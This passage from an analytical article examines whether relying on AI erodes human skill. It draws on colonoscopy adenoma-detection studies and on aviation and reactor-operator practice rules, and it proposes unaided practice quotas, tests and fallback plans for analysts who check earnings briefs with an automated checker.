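Several other things could explain the drop. The patients differed between the two periods, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest beforehand, as one would expect if those centres had simply had a lucky three months. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully,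 but the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. This suggests that something besides lost skill affected detection. Budzyń and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse through exposure to AI. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection both with and without AI. After statistical adjustment, the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

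Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation for the drop. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months. They say this to rule out a gradual drift unrelated to AI, but it also counts against a rapid loss of skill. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors more likely became less attentive when working without it, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar.

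A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
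|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed reliably between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because they had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

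Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary. A temporary lapse in attention would do an employer the most damage on the first day of an AI outage, but wouldn't require months of retraining.

Okumura and colleagues studied one centre from 2021 to 2023 in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline there. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study can't rule out some harm from AI.

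This mostly concerns people who learned the job before AI arrived. The effect on people who learn with AI is even less certain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped trainees find more adenomas while they used it. According to the review, how they later perform without AI is the most important question for research. Bainbridge long ago raised the same concern about the second generation of operators.

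### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation has been automated for longer, and Gan and Gan summarise several studies of it. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a concern for checking a brief, which also depends on thinking skills.

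Neither result proves that practice maintains skills, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often, and those who fly one kind of route may differ from the rest in other ways. But both results agree with earlier research on skills in general, which found that people lose mental skills and accuracy faster than physical skills when they don't use them. The results also suggest that a firm shouldn't assume an analyst with 20 years' experience is still good at checking.

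Some regulators require recent practice. In the US, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

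When people are only encouraged to practise a skill, there may be nobody who knows whether they do. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to build manual flying into normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Each analyst might check 20 of the earnings briefs a quarter with the automated checker switched off. At 34 minutes each, this would take about 11 hours, or 2% to 3% of the analyst's working time. Once a year the firm would test analysts with planted errors. If an analyst did badly, a colleague would recheck their work until the analyst passed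 another test.

The minimum of 20 briefs a quarter is only a guess, and the seven-shift rule likewise measures attendance rather than skill. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch. If analysts who check 20 briefs a quarter get worse at unaided tests, the firm should require more practice or try a different kind. If they do just as well with ten, it can require only ten and save the time.

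A large firm could find out whether its automated checker weakens skill by introducing it to teams in random order and regularly testing every team without it. Teams still waiting for the checker would show how much performance changes for other reasons, such as a busy season. The Polish study couldn't separate such changes from the effect of AI. Offering extra training to randomly chosen teams would show whether the training prevents a decline.

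### When a firm needs less human skill

An organisation doesn't always need people who can take over at once. If the automated checker for earnings briefs fails and the client can wait two days, the firm can hold the briefs until the checker works again. It can also suspend the service, bring in outside experts, or keep a second checker. Gan and Gan accept that any of these can reduce the human reserve an organisation needs, sometimes to zero. Paying for skill that nobody will use would then waste money.

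Reviewing more strictly during an outage also helps. With a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, even the staff with the best checker in Gan and Gan's model would start by detecting 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, and they would need roughly half as much skill to reach 90%. The firm would have to redo or delay more good work, which it could tolerate for a few days, though keeping this up for a year would be expensive.

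How far a firm can rely on these options depends on the work. A hospital can postpone a routine scan but not an emergency one. A second checker is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Delay also doesn't help with errors the checker could never find, such as a brief that leaves out the sale of a division. People have to catch those even when all the software is working.

Finally, a firm can delay work only if it knows something is wrong. An automated checker that stops recognising year-to-date totals after a software update may keep marking every brief as correct. The firm then won't delay anything, and only analysts who still open the filings might notice the problem.
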